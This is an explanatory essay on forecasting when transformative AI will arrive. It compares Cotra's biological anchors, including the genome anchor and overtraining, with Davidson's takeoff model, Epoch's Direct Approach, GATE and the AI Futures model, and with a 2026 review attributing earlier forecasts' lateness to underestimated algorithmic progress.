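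Readers of the update also debated the scaling results of Hoffmann and colleagues. Cotra took them to mean that a transformative model would need more data than she had thought, because her method fixes the model's size first. One reader found this puzzling, since a more efficient way to train should bring transformative AI closer. Another pointed out that the answer depends on what stays fixed:

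- For a model of a given size, a higher recommended amount of data raises the compute estimate.
- For a given loss, a better split between size and data lowers it.

The same ambiguity affects how people interpret overtrained models. If they fix the size at 750 million parameters and assume 36 trillion data points, the anchor's estimate rises 1,700-fold. If they fix the loss instead, they find that a larger model could have matched Qwen3-0.6B with about 1/81 of the compute. Neither calculation shows how much compute a transformative model would need, but the second explains why small models' token counts are a bad guide to the minimum compute required.

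Another reader argued that brains may be larger than they need to be for their abilities. An animal can't easily double its experience, because it would have to live twice as long or take in information twice as fast. Evolution may therefore improve performance more easily by enlarging the brain. Developers can get more text much more easily, so they might match a brain with a smaller model trained on more data. This is perhaps the best argument that overtraining is relevant to biological anchors in general, although it concerns the size of the brain, not of the genome.

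### Forecasts that don't use the genome

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model keeps a compute requirement based on the brain but adds the effect of AI on AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson's model divides research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20 percent of them to automating all of them. Effective compute is compute adjusted for better algorithms, so doubling training efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of chips. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, which makes effective compute grow faster. Epoch AI's GATE model works in a similar way.

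Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, estimates how much scientific text a judge would have to read to tell whether a model or a scientist wrote it. It does not rely on biology. According to Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, the central assumption is that a model whose work is indistinguishable from a person's is as competent as that person. The method therefore treats a model as able to automate science if it can fool the judge for the length of a scientific paper.

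The loss formula connects this to training compute. The loss above the floor E measures how much evidence the average token gives a perfect judge. A judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90 percent certain needs about

tokens = 2.2 / (L − E).

People are slower judges than a perfect judge, so the method multiplies the number of tokens a perfect judge would need by a slowdown factor. By the refitted formula, Qwen3-0.6B has a loss 0.45 above E, the irreducible loss, so a perfect judge would need about five tokens to tell its text from human writing. A person with a slowdown factor of 10 would need about 50. Even unlimited training text would hardly raise these figures, because the model is already so close to the lowest loss a model of its size can reach. Under the Direct Approach, no amount of overtraining would make an ordinary genome-sized model transformative.

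For a 10,000-token paper and a slowdown factor of 10, the loss has to be within 0.0022 of E. A compute-optimal model would need about 1.5 × 10³⁴ FLOP to reach that loss, five times the genome anchor's median. The two figures are close mostly by coincidence, since a slowdown factor of 20 would lower the compute requirement about 50-fold. The calculation also extrapolates the formula far beyond any training run. Epoch AI treats its estimate as an upper bound, because AI could transform science without being able to imitate scientists perfectly. Convergence Analysis found that the forecast was sensitive to both the slowdown factor and the length of text, and that correcting the 2022 scaling law made the forecast date earlier.

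The AI Futures model bases its estimate on test results instead of the brain. It extends the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would take to automate all of an AI company's coding, then models how this automation would speed up further research. Its developers consider benchmark trends better evidence than comparisons with the brain, now that models are capable enough to test on long tasks. But they think forecasts based on the brain have a surprisingly good record.

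| Forecast | Basis for the compute requirement | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Six biological anchors | around 2050 |
| Cotra, 2022 | The same approach, with a lower bar and shorter horizons | 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Biological anchors | 2040 or 2043 |
| Direct Approach, 2023 | Loss formula | 2033 |
| GATE | Biological anchors | 2034 |
| AI Futures model, 2025 | METR's time horizons | 2032 |

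(The two dates for Davidson come from different accounts of the model. The medians are not strictly comparable, because the AI Futures figure is for the full automation of coding and the others are for broader milestones.)

### The 2026 review

Astral Codex Ten attributes the late date in Cotra's forecast mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. It draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the earlier forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their estimates of spending and chip prices were fairly accurate, but algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had expected a gain of about 30 percent.

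Cotra said she spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimize for a task that no model can do yet. Later research found faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 model had become an easy task.

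The assumed growth rate has a large effect on the forecast. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, ten orders of magnitude less than the genome anchor's median. Effective compute would close that gap in 18 years if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in less than 10 if it grew 10.7-fold. By comparison, raising the anchor's data requirement from 21 billion to 36 trillion data points would add about six years at the slower rate and three at the faster one. These figures assume constant growth, which spending can't sustain indefinitely.

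When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, the model's median forecast moved to 2030. This gives the review's diagnosis limited support. Nobody knows yet when transformative AI will arrive, so the review judges the corrected forecast by how well it agrees with current expectations. The error in growth could still be hiding an error in the compute requirement.

### How far a 10 percent weight can move the forecast

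For any amount of compute, Cotra's combined forecast is a weighted average of the probabilities, under each hypothesis, that this amount is enough. The genome anchor has a weight of 10 percent, so it can contribute at most 10 percentage points to the combined probability.

The genome anchor's actual influence is smaller still. At the combined median, the hypotheses together give a probability of 50 percent. The anchor's median is somewhat lower, so more than half of its probability lies below this point. If that share is 75 percent, the anchor contributes 7.5 of the 50 points.

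| Change to the genome anchor | Probability that the original median amount of compute is enough |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Removed, with the other weights scaled up | 47% |
| Moved far below the median | 52.5% |
| Moved far above the median | 42.5% |

In Cotra's 2020 forecast, the probability of transformative AI rose by a little over two percentage points a year between 2036 and the median. Removing the genome anchor would therefore delay the median by about a year, and raising it so high that it no longer mattered would delay the median by three or four years. Similarly, according to the review, the highest and lowest of the other hypotheses roughly cancel out, so keeping only the hypothesis of a brain-sized network with horizons of hours to days would give almost the same date.
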